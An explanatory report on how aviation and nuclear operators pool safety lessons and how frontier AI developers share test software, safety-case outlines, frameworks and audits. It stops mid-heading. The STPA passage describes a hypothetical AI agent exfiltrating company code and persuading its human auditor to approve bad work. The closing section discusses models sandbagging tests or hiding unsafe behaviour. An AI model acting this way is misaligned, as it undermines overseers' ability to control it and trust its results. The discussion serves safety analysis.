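Both regulators have started with narrow uses, where a developer can describe the operating conditions fairly completely. A runway detector may work only for certain airports, cameras and weather, and a second airline could check whether its own flights fall within those limits. Retraining the network on new pictures produces a different component, even if the surrounding code stays the same. The developer then has to show how much of the old evidence still applies.

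## How operators pool experience and inspect one another

Once a design is in service, operators learn things about it that the manufacturer and regulator did not know when it was approved, often through mistakes that nearly cause an accident. A company that hears about another's mistake can fix the same weakness before it causes harm. Aviation collects these lessons mainly through confidential reports and flight data. The US nuclear industry also sends teams of operators to inspect one another's plants.

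### From a near miss to a fleet-wide change

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Suppose a crew descends towards a mountain airport at night, gets a terrain warning and climbs away. The captain realises that the chart was easy to misread and sends NASA a report. NASA's analysts may phone the captain for details. They then remove anything that identifies the crew or the airline, return the part of the form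 with the captain's name as proof of filing, and add the account to a public database. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA immediately.

FAA regulations bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. The captain also gets some protection if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from an air traffic controller. The agency can still record a violation, but it normally won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the captain reported within ten days, the mistake was not deliberate, and the captain had no other violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report, which helps with the free-rider problem.

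Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, however many there are, because crews choose what to report. The FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system (ASIAS), which began in 2007, combines them with radar tracks, weather records and data from airliners' flight recorders. Airlines contribute under agreements that keep them anonymous and prevent the FAA from using the data against them. In the example, an analyst could search the recorder data for terrain warnings at the same airport and might find that 40 other crews had one in the same place.

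The finding then goes to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies that dates from the late 1990s. Its members work out the cause of the problem, compare possible fixes by how much risk each would remove and how practical it would be, and agree to adopt the best ones voluntarily. They might redraw the chart, raise the minimum altitude on the approach and add the case to pilot training at every airline. Analysts can later check whether the warnings have become rarer. According to the FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* (2025), the agency is adding artificial intelligence to ASIAS to help analyse its large amounts of data.

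CAST set out to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 80% in ten years, and the FAA says the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA also credits new aircraft, new regulations and other work. For example, CAST promoted better terrain-warning equipment, but the FAA also made that equipment compulsory on airliners by 2005. There was no similar group of airlines outside the programme to compare with, and fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change the figure a great deal. CAST probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the fall it accounts for.

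Pooled data is also useless if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In May 2025, the FAA and the airlines discussed other airports where charted helicopter routes run close to aeroplane traffic.

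### Inside an INPO evaluation

INPO began in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Members of its board told the NRC that within about two months of the accident, many in the industry saw that they needed a way to help one another focus on safety.

One of the most detailed public accounts of how INPO works comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. At the time, INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A typical team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and a week or two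 writing and reviewing its report. On site, it examined equipment, observed how people worked, and watched operators respond to problems in a simulator. INPO discouraged checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.

The visiting operators teach the plant what works elsewhere and take home what the plant does better. INPO's chief executive said in 2010 that about 13,000 people had served as reviewers, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), based on an interview with an INPO executive, reports that INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan.

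If the team finds a serious enough weakness, INPO records it and its causes and works with the plant to correct it. INPO also reports on individual events and industry-wide trends, with recommendations for other plants. It posts useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant they came from, and it shares solutions that have worked as well as warnings. It also keeps a database of component failures, described in *Nuclear (Information) Power* (Lochbaum, 2016). Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used ten years of these records to study how emergency diesel generators fail. A single plant has too few generators to learn this from its own experience.

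Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the industry, complains that he can't cite any INPO event reports because INPO keeps them secret, whereas NASA's aviation database is public. Secrecy probably makes plants more candid with INPO, but it also keeps outsiders from checking how good the inspections are.

INPO also handles the accreditation of training programmes for plant staff. An accrediting board appoints a panel of five for each decision, including three people who don't work for a nuclear utility. Accreditation lasts six years. It is the only part of INPO's work tied directly to federal regulation. NRC rules require adequate training, and the NRC reviews INPO's process every year to confirm that it meets those rules.

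After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, operators extended peer review to other countries through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). INPO works alongside WANO's Atlanta centre, which covers plants in countries including Canada, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. WANO is now adopting a version of INPO's continuous monitoring. The method has therefore spread to organisations with very different owners and regulators, though mostly to plants with large reactors of established types.

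### Why plants put up with it

Chief executives have a personal stake in the results. Once a year, INPO's president gathers them privately and reads out every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. Around 2011, 80% to 90% of sites got a 1 or a 2. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant the site had to shut down, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes the chairman of American Electric Power, whose utilities ran dozens of power plants. He said he always knew what was going on at its two nuclear units in Michigan but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units in Ohio.

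A poor grade can also cost a plant money, because the industry's collective insurer considers it when setting premiums. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute. Devanney, who writes an opinion blog, argues that the utilities founded INPO when they realised they were insuring one another, and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. But in 1979 an owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, which was small compared with the cost of a plant, so in the early years utilities probably had more to fear from a second accident turning the public against all of them. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million in 1988, and it is now well over $100 million.

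The NRC reinforces these private pressures. INPO meets with it four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants, so a utility that ignores INPO risks dealing with an agency that can order it to shut down. INPO and the NRC also work together openly, for example on the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for an international nuclear safety treaty. Responsible Care never expelled a member, whereas INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay their start-up until they had fixed specific problems.

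The oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but can't replace it. It cited the failure of a voluntary programme that let large US investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The regulator's chairman ended the programme four years later, after banks had failed to prepare for a sharp fall in house prices, and called it fundamentally flawed. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for voluntary AI bodies from those in nuclear power and aviation, and addresses some of its recommendations to national regulators.

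### Did nuclear plants become safer?

INPO's chief executive said in 2010 that a typical US reactor had gone from producing about 63% of its maximum possible annual output in the 1980s to 91%, and from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none. These are impressive changes, but INPO has an interest in taking credit for them, and the figures don't show what would have happened without it.

The best independent evidence comes from *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), a study of unplanned outages at 47 US plants that were running before 1976. It followed the plants until the end of 1991, through 5,349 operating spells (the periods between outages). Most unplanned outages begin with a rapid emergency shutdown, known as a scram. A scram strains the equipment and gives the safety systems another chance to fail, so plants with fewer scrams should be safer.

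Simply counting outages per year would have been misleading. A plant that is already shut down can't have an unplanned shutdown, and plants spent more time out of service after Three Mile Island. The risk also changes during a spell. It is high in the first few days after a restart, then falls and levels off, and rises again if the plant runs for a long time. David and his co-authors therefore used a proportional hazards model:

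h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(a + bx)

Here h(t) is the risk of an unplanned outage at time t after a restart, given that the plant has run without one until then. The term h₀(t) is the usual pattern of risk over a spell, which is the same for every plant. The number a measures how risky a particular plant was in a particular period. The term x represents the conditions at the start of the spell, such as the time since the last refuelling, and b measures their effect. If a spell ended in a planned outage, the model used only the fact that the plant had run until then without an unplanned outage.

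On average, the risk was 20% lower (plus or minus about seven percentage points) in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower (plus or minus about five) in 1986–91. Over the whole period, the risk fell by a statistically significant amount in 27 of the 47 plants, and no plant had a significant rise. Of the 15 plants that started with the highest risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 that started with the lowest.

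David and colleagues couldn't say how much of this was due to INPO. Every US utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Meanwhile, the NRC had increased its inspections, required more training and better control rooms, and in the late 1980s kept several plants shut for years. Utilities also bought more training equipment, going from 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 to 71 by 1988.

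The timing at least suggests that the reforms as a whole made a difference. Plants usually improve fastest when they are new, but these plants improved faster in their second decade, when the new training and monitoring would have taken effect. The worst plants also improved most, and INPO and the NRC had good reason to concentrate on them.

Luck could explain part of that last pattern. Some plants with bad records in the late 1970s had probably been unlucky, and their records would have improved anyway. The study rejects this explanation because the best plants stayed about as good as before instead of getting worse. But if all plants were becoming safer while luck evened out, the worst would probably improve a lot and the best would change little. The only three plants whose estimated risk rose were among the six that had started with the lowest risk. However, luck can't explain why the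 average fell by half.

Fewer outages don't necessarily mean a lower risk of disaster. Three Mile Island 1, which stood next to the reactor that melted, had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants before the accident. It had the same valve flaw that played a major part in the accident, but the flaw had not caused a high rate of outages.

Together, the 27 plants that improved significantly lost 125 fewer days a year to unplanned outages, which saved about $48 million a year in replacement power, slightly more than INPO's 1985 budget of $44 million. This doesn't show that INPO paid for itself, because the utilities also spent heavily on training and repairs, and the 19 plants with no significant change lost more days than before. INPO still claims that its work lowers costs. Jeff Place, the executive whom Gallier interviewed, told E&E News that recovering from even a very simple scram costs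 roughly $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Place represents INPO, and the outage study implies a much smaller saving of under $2 million a year for each plant that improved.

*The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998), an MIT master's thesis, uses a computer simulation of how information moves between INPO and the industry, linked to an existing model of a utility. According to Camacho, the simulated plants had fewer unexpected shutdowns and spent more time at full output. The simulation shows how INPO could produce these benefits, but it can't show that INPO did, because the results depend on the model's assumptions about learning.

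### Learning from other companies' accidents

Reactor builders apparently learned little from one another's projects. Studies of accidents in other industries are more encouraging, though they show that companies learn more readily under some conditions than others.

Haunschild and Sullivan, in *Learning from Complexity* (2002), studied accidents and lesser incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier problems had more varied causes later had lower accident rates, perhaps because it was harder to blame the pilot every time and stop investigating. Mainly airlines with a narrow range of business benefited, while those with more complex operations seemed less able to use the information. This suggests that a shared database is more useful if it contains many kinds of failure, although a company still has to be able to apply what it reads.

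*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) examined accident costs at large US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. It compared each railroad's accident rate with the rate expected from its own past and its competitors' records. Railroads close to that rate learned mainly from their own accidents, while those well above or below it learned more from other companies' accidents. A company with an ordinary safety record may therefore be the least likely to study its competitors' failures. INPO reduces this problem by visiting every plant, including those that think they are doing fine.

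Madsen and Desai, in *Failing to Learn?* (2010), used orbital rocket launches around the world to compare how much organisations learn from success and failure. Launch organisations improved more after failures than after successes, and what they learned from failures stayed useful for longer. If that is generally true, it is a strong argument for pooling, because a safe company has few failures of its own to learn from.

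None of these studies was an experiment. An organisation may improve after a failure because a regulator or an insurer forces it to, whether or not it has understood the cause.

Nuclear operators have also repeated mistakes they had already shared. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, notes in *Best Practices in the Management of an Operating Experience Programme* that most plants have a system for learning from events, yet significant events keep recurring because plants don't apply the lessons. It lists isolation, overconfidence and a lack of openness among the barriers to applying them. Lochbaum found that very few events in US nuclear reports were happening for the first time. In December 2005, for instance, a stray bullet from a guards' firing range hit a plant worker in the leg. In May 2009, bullets escaped from another plant's range and hit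 buildings inside the security fence. Plants can also lose a lesson years after acting on it, as staff leave or a later fix undoes the earlier one.

### Reactor startups and INPO

INPO developed its methods at large power stations run by established utilities. Dozens of companies in the United States now want to build different kinds of reactor, many of them much smaller, and most have never built one. In April 2026, Camacho reported that Natura Resources was the only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors to have joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

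Some companies said it was too early to decide. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said that applying INPO's model to smaller reactors raises questions, and that before committing, Aalo wanted to know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. Last Energy and Deep Fission also left the possibility open, and Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as that year. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, said startups are trying to make money and will question anything that doesn't directly help them do so. They have not seen INPO make a plant more reliable, so they tend to regard it as more red tape.

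Intellectual property is another obstacle, since the startups are using their designs to compete for investors. INPO has signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and set up a committee where newcomers can say what they need. Place told E&E News that INPO was in contact with most of the leading companies. INPO's supplier programme already had 11 reactor vendors, including newcomers such as X-energy and TerraPower.

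Place accepts that INPO developed around large conventional reactors but thinks most of its experience will still apply to new designs. People make mistakes at any plant, and the equipment that turns heat into electricity is often similar. INPO's staff also help support a gas-cooled reactor in China through WANO. These are reasonable arguments for reusing its advice on training, maintenance and management. INPO's records on how water-cooled reactors fail are less likely to apply to a reactor cooled by gas or liquid metal.

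The pressures that keep companies in INPO are also weaker for the startups. Many have no plant to insure, and their chief executives aren't expecting an INPO grade. The NRC's training rule gives companies a reason to work with INPO, but under the pilot programme the Department of Energy authorises the reactors instead of the NRC. The NRC plans fewer inspections at power plants, and its chairman has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. INPO helped to build that culture at the existing utilities, so the culture there is weak evidence that companies that haven't joined will have it too.

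In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO as a full member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). It is building a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming and plans to apply to the NRC for an operating licence by March 2028, under rules that require it to meet the training standard. TerraPower was already in the supplier programme and is not one of the nine companies in the pilot. Its membership shows that a company with a new reactor design can join, but TerraPower had stronger reasons to do so than a startup still years from running a commercial plant.

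## Which safety practices AI developers already share

Organisations that build or test frontier AI models share software, tests, outlines for safety arguments and methods of managing risk. Testing software is the easiest to share, because it does much the same job for any model. A finding that one company's model is safe enough is the hardest to share, because other companies have different models.

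### Testing software

Testing an AI agent involves giving it tasks and tools, keeping it inside a sandbox, scoring its work and recording what it did. The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote a program called Inspect to handle this and released it free in May 2024. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to it. Other government institutes also use Inspect, and METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, has built its own testing platform on top of it.

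Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* describes the advantages and disadvantages for a second user. Apollo, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, already had its own software and spent three months trying Inspect before switching. It expected to avoid months of work on new features such as secure sandboxes, but thought it might spend weeks moving its old tests across and fixing new bugs. It also gave up some control, and the efficiency of software built more narrowly for its own purposes. These were forecasts, but Apollo committed its own staff time based on them.

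In June 2026 AISI also published a guide to the systems it runs around Inspect, such as those that isolate untrusted code and control spending on AI companies' models. According to the guide, most serious testing teams build such systems from scratch and rarely document them. A team that copies AISI's systems still has to choose its tests, decide how much isolation those tests need and run them on its own model.

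### Shared tests

Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. AISI started it in 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and Canada's Vector Institute. It held more than 70 tests in mid-2025 and more than 200 a year later. The tests cover subjects such as programming, hacking and whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Most of the tests come from research papers, and somebody has to make each one work reliably for other people. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, describe how volunteers do this in five-week projects, with one manager for every five to ten engineers. They plan the new version, write it and check one another's work in pairs. They then run a leading model on it, and if the score differs from the published one by more than 5%, they investigate. Such gaps are fairly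 common, because researchers often don't publish the exact settings they used.

To save money, volunteers often check only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 will buy. Suppose a model's true score is 60% and a volunteer tests it on 100 questions. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, a perfect copy of the test would fail the check about a quarter of the time. A faulty copy that scores models 5 points too low would pass about half the time.

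This may be one reason why users still do their own checking. Arcadia Impact's *inspect evals*, a funding appeal from September 2025, reports that users in the British and American governments' AI institutes had trouble trusting the tests and repeated the quality checks themselves. Some tests crashed, and others went wrong without anyone noticing, for example after a change in software they relied on. Abbas and her co-authors also warn that an error in a shared test could spread to everyone who uses it.

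Sharing a test has another benefit, which is that it makes comparisons between models more precise. Suppose model A gets 60% of 400 questions right and model B gets 65%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The 95% margin of error is then 6.7 points, so the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. But if both models answered the same questions, an analyst can compare them question by question. The standard error is s/√N, where N is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two models' scores on each question. If only B was right on 10% of the questions and only A was right on 5%, the margin shrinks to 3.8 points and the gap is probably real.

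This requires testers to share their results on each question as well as the test. Abbas and colleagues proposed a database of trusted results, partly because organisations waste computing power by reproducing one another's results. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common format and a shared store for results, with converters for Inspect and other testing programs. A common format makes results easier to find and compare, but the reader still has to decide whether the original tester ran the test properly.

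The collection is cheap to maintain but has struggled to raise money, which looks like a free-rider problem. Arcadia Impact estimated that it had delivered about £110,000 of work, mostly under contracts with AISI that began in January 2025. It wanted the equivalent of three full-time staff, but its £53,000 for the next three months paid for only 1.2. Three would have cost £90,000 for those three months, or £360,000 a year. If the four main users it named (AISI, its American counterpart, METR and the research institute RAND) had split that equally, each would have paid for three-quarters of one employee. Instead, Arcadia asked the public for $50,000. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, contributed $10,000 from a grant-making budget and said that a large funder ought to provide hundreds of thousands or millions.

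Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection of tests and accepts code only from contributors it has approved, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Anyone else can list a test they keep elsewhere, which leaves more of the upkeep to the test's author.

### Outlines for a safety case

A safety-case template saves a developer from deciding how to structure its argument. Goemans and colleagues published one in 2024 for arguing that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous in cyberattacks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) gives an outline that could suit many kinds of risk.

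The developer begins by claiming that its system is safe to use in a stated setting. It lists the losses it must prevent, the hazards that could cause each loss and the commands that should prevent each hazard. It then lists how each command could go wrong and why, and for each cause gives evidence that a safeguard deals with it. If a safeguard later changes, the developer can see which parts of the argument depend on it.

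A second developer can copy the outline but has to fill in nearly all the contents for its own system. The outline also can't include hazards that nobody thought of. To find those, the developer needs a search method, and Mylius borrowed one from aerospace.

### A hazard method applied to AI

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, treats an accident as a failure of control. The failure may be a wrong command or a right one given too late, and it can happen even when every component works as designed. The 737 MAX crashes fit this description, since the flight-control software MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. Engineers also use STPA for cars, railways and defence.

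Mylius applied it to an imaginary AI company from a safety case sketch by Korbak and colleagues earlier in 2025. The company lets an AI agent run research experiments on its computers, but the agent might try to send secret code to outsiders. Other AI models and a human auditor check the agent's work.

Mylius began the four-step analysis by listing losses, such as stolen intellectual property, and the hazards that could lead to them. He examined one of 18 hazards in detail, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. He then drew a diagram of the people, teams, AI models and ordinary software involved, showing which can give commands to which and what information comes back.

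He then asked how each command could be unsafe. For the command to shut the agent down, the answers were roughly these.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The security team leaves the agent running during a theft |
| The command is a mistake | The team shuts the agent down when there has been no theft |
| The timing is wrong | The team waits too long after an attempted theft |
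| The duration is wrong | The team keeps the agent off long after fixing the problem |

These questions serve the same purpose as the guide words in chemical engineers' HAZOP studies, but apply to commands instead of flows and pressures.

The last step is to ask why each failure might happen. The security team might delay a shutdown because managers want an urgent project finished and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. Once the company knows this, it can give the team that authority before an emergency.

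Mylius examined four unsafe commands and found several causes that the earlier sketch had not made explicit, including the delayed shutdown. The agent might also persuade the human auditor to approve bad work, and nothing confirmed that an order to clear the agent's memory had succeeded. A test of the AI model alone would miss several of these causes because they involve people and management.

This doesn't prove that STPA is better than other methods. Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be complete, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. Benjamin Hilton, who co-wrote the sketch, supervised Mylius's project, which probably helped Mylius understand the imaginary company. A trial at a real company would be a better test.

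Mylius doesn't say how many hours the analysis took. His best figure for the effort involved comes from Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of its services. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks.

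He expects many parts of an analysis to be reusable for other threats, and perhaps for other products. He also suggests that developers agree on common terms and diagrams through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Each company would still have to describe its own system accurately. Nobody has measured how much less a second AI analysis would cost than the first.

### Developers' safety frameworks

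Most leading developers have published a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities they will test for and describes what they will do if they find them. A new developer can copy the general structure of an existing framework in an afternoon. It then has to work out where to set its thresholds, how to test for them and whether its safeguards are good enough.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards. Under both, organisations assign responsibility, compare their findings with set criteria, choose safeguards and provide for later revision, though the details differ a good deal.

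| Task | Developers' frameworks | Risk standards |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | Usually start from a fixed list of catastrophic risks | Ask for a broad, systematic search |
| Deciding what is acceptable | Describe dangerous abilities, mostly in words | Define likelihood and severity, and justify the limits |
| Analysing risks | Rely mainly on tests of the model | Combine several methods to estimate the level of risk |
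| Choosing safeguards | Name specific measures for AI | Give general advice, and ask for a plan and reasons |

Some features of the frameworks had little or no counterpart in the general standards. For example, some developers run quick tests for early signs of a dangerous ability and investigate more fully if a result is positive. Some also invite outsiders to attack their safeguards, or release a model in stages. Conversely, most frameworks did not define risk, discuss the limits of the developer's knowledge or explain how a test result translates into a chance of harm.

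That last omission makes the frameworks hard to reuse. Any aircraft manufacturer can compare its design with the same numerical limit on catastrophic failures. But Amazon has one threshold for each type of risk, while OpenAI has two. Nobody can say whether reaching one company's threshold is as dangerous as reaching another's.

### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its thresholds, called AI Safety Levels, loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Precautions at the four biosafety levels range from lab coats and hand-washing at level 1 to sealed cabinets or pressurised suits at level 4. Anthropic borrowed the principles that more dangerous material needs stricter containment and that the containment should be ready before the work begins.

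The evidence behind biosafety levels does not carry over to the safety levels used for AI. A laboratory can look up which level a familiar microbe needs in published guidance, which draws on decades of experience with infections. An AI developer has to test each new model to find out which level it needs, and has no comparable record of accidents to show whether the precautions at that level are enough.

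Anthropic has changed the scheme several times. In the original 2023 version, a level described both a model and the safeguards it needed. Since a 2024 revision, a level has described only the safeguards, and a model's abilities determine when it needs stronger ones. Anthropic first used level 3 in May 2025, as a precaution, when it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic rewrote its whole safety policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Biosafety rules make no such exception for laboratories with close competitors.

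### Borrowing from established risk management

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) criticise developers' frameworks for generally ignoring the literature on risk. Their alternative, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries, has four parts: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and deciding who is responsible.

They want developers to start with a limit on risk, such as a 10% chance per year that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts would then estimate which tests a model would have to pass before it could cause that much risk, and how well the safeguards would have to work. If R is the risk without safeguards and T is the limit, the safeguards must remove at least this share of the risk:

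1 − T/R

Suppose a model would create a 40% risk without safeguards, and the limit is 10%. The safeguards then have to remove 75% of the risk. If the next model would create an 80% risk, its safeguards have to remove 87.5%. If the developer can't achieve that, it has to stop development until it can. Most of the preparation can happen before the final training run, so the process doesn't have to delay every release.

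AI developers can easily reuse the calculation, but not the numbers that go into it. A chemical company can look up how often a type of valve fails, whereas an AI developer has to rely on expert opinion about attacks that may never have happened. The framework at least makes those opinions visible, so that others can challenge them.

*AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recommends borrowing from finance, cybersecurity, corporate risk management and environmental assessment instead of from nuclear power, because AI changes quickly, has malicious users, creates many kinds of risk and can harm people outside the company. This is sensible advice for threats that change from month to month. But nuclear accidents also harm outsiders, and a hazard analysis method such as STPA can be useful in a fast-moving industry if companies repeat the analysis.

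### Management standards

The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI, so a hospital, a bank or a frontier developer could use it. It divides the work into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which correspond closely to the four parts that Campos and colleagues propose. It gives users a vocabulary and a list of tasks, but they have to decide what to measure and how much risk to accept. Other researchers have written versions for general-purpose models, which saves each developer some of the work of adapting the framework.

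ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole. Independent auditors can certify that a company follows it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate. A customer can then rely on the certificate instead of inspecting the company's management. However, the certificate covers the company's way of working and doesn't show that any particular model is safe. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also certified management systems, but this had no significant effect on accidents.

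General standards also change slowly. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews its standards every five years, and a developer may replace its models several times in that period. The delay matters more for a list of tests or safeguards than for a rule about who is responsible for safety.

### Auditing AI companies

An audit is the least reusable of these practices because its conclusion applies to one company at one time. But auditors can share their methods, and insurers, investors and customers can all use the same report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

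| Level | What the auditors do | Duration | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Test one system and see limited internal information | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Check wider company practice against records and interviews | Months | $1 million or more | By mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Monitor the company continuously, with full access to its models | Years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
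| AAL-4 | Look for deliberate deception, including hidden computing | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. At AAL-1, auditors might report that they found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would rely mostly on what the company told them about anything they had not tested. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether it had followed its release rules.

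The proposal emphasizes what it calls abstraction errors, in which auditors reach a correct conclusion about one system and readers apply it to the whole company. For example, a company might have strong safeguards on its public chatbot while its own staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions. Auditors therefore need to examine management, computing hardware and internal models as well as the public product.

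Few existing assessments go that far. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside testers had only an ordinary user's access, and companies often updated their systems without giving testers a chance to repeat the work. METR carried out one of the first reviews to reach AAL-1, examining Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Some of the proposal's many authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing.

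The proposal describes its prices as very uncertain. It suggests that automation and spreading set-up costs could make audits cheaper, but that auditors may need to spend more on computing as risks grow, which could cancel the saving. None of the available figures for AI tests, hazard analyses or audits shows costs falling as more organisations reuse a practice. On these estimates, one AAL-2 audit would cost about twice as much as a year of maintaining Inspect Evals with the three staff Arcadia wanted.

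## Why evidence about one AI model may not hold for the next

AI developers can share testing software and outlines for safety arguments, but their test results apply to particular models, which they usually replace within months. Before reusing evidence about an old product, an engineer has to check whether the new one differs in a way that matters. For a valve or an aircraft seat, a drawing and a few measurements may be enough. Nobody has an equally good way to check an AI model. If the developer has to repeat all the work for each model, then q, the share of the work to be redone, is 1 and reuse saves nothing.

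### What has to stay the same

Engineers can carry evidence from one product to the next if four conditions hold. The new product must work in the same way as the old one, people must use it in much the same situations, and its behaviour must stay within a range that tests can cover. The hazard must also be one that doesn't adapt to get round the safeguard, such as pressure in a reactor with a relief valve.

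A new AI model fails the first condition, or at least nobody can show that it meets it. Two valves of the same design contain the same parts and wear out in the same way, but a new model has different weights from the old one, and its developer can't read them to see which of the old model's behaviours have survived. Faults are also harder to recognise in AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies to AI a theory developed for physical engineering about how organisations get used to warning signs. An engineer can measure how far a rocket's rubber seal has eroded, but when an AI model behaves oddly, it is often unclear whether anything is wrong.

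The second condition is a known operational profile, meaning that assessors know how the system will be used. People use general-purpose models for anything from writing essays to managing computer networks, and those uses can change even when the model doesn't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an assessment made under restricted access may no longer hold once someone connects the model to more powerful tools or offers it to different users. Ariane 5's guidance software failed in a similar way when it was reused on a different flight path.

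A model's range of behaviour is also too wide to test fully. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, observes that the possible inputs and outputs of a capable model are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish how often it fails overall. People often discover a model's new abilities only after its release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out that a model has a given harmful ability.

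The fourth condition fails because criminals look for ways round a safeguard, and a model may do so too. A capability test is informative only if the model does its best, but a model that can tell it is being tested might do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Navaie adds that good behaviour in a test can be evidence of either safety or deception, because the model may be hiding unsafe behaviour. The older industries have some experience with hazards that react to safeguards, since airport security staff deal with people who try to smuggle weapons past them, but an engineer who calculates how often a valve jams can ignore the possibility of such a reaction.

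Copies of a single model come much closer to meeting these conditions, because every copy contains the same numbers until someone retrains it. A second company can therefore learn a good deal from the first company's tests, though it still has to check its own tools, users and safeguards. This makes evidence about an AI model easier to reuse across organisations than across model generations.

### How an inability argument lapses

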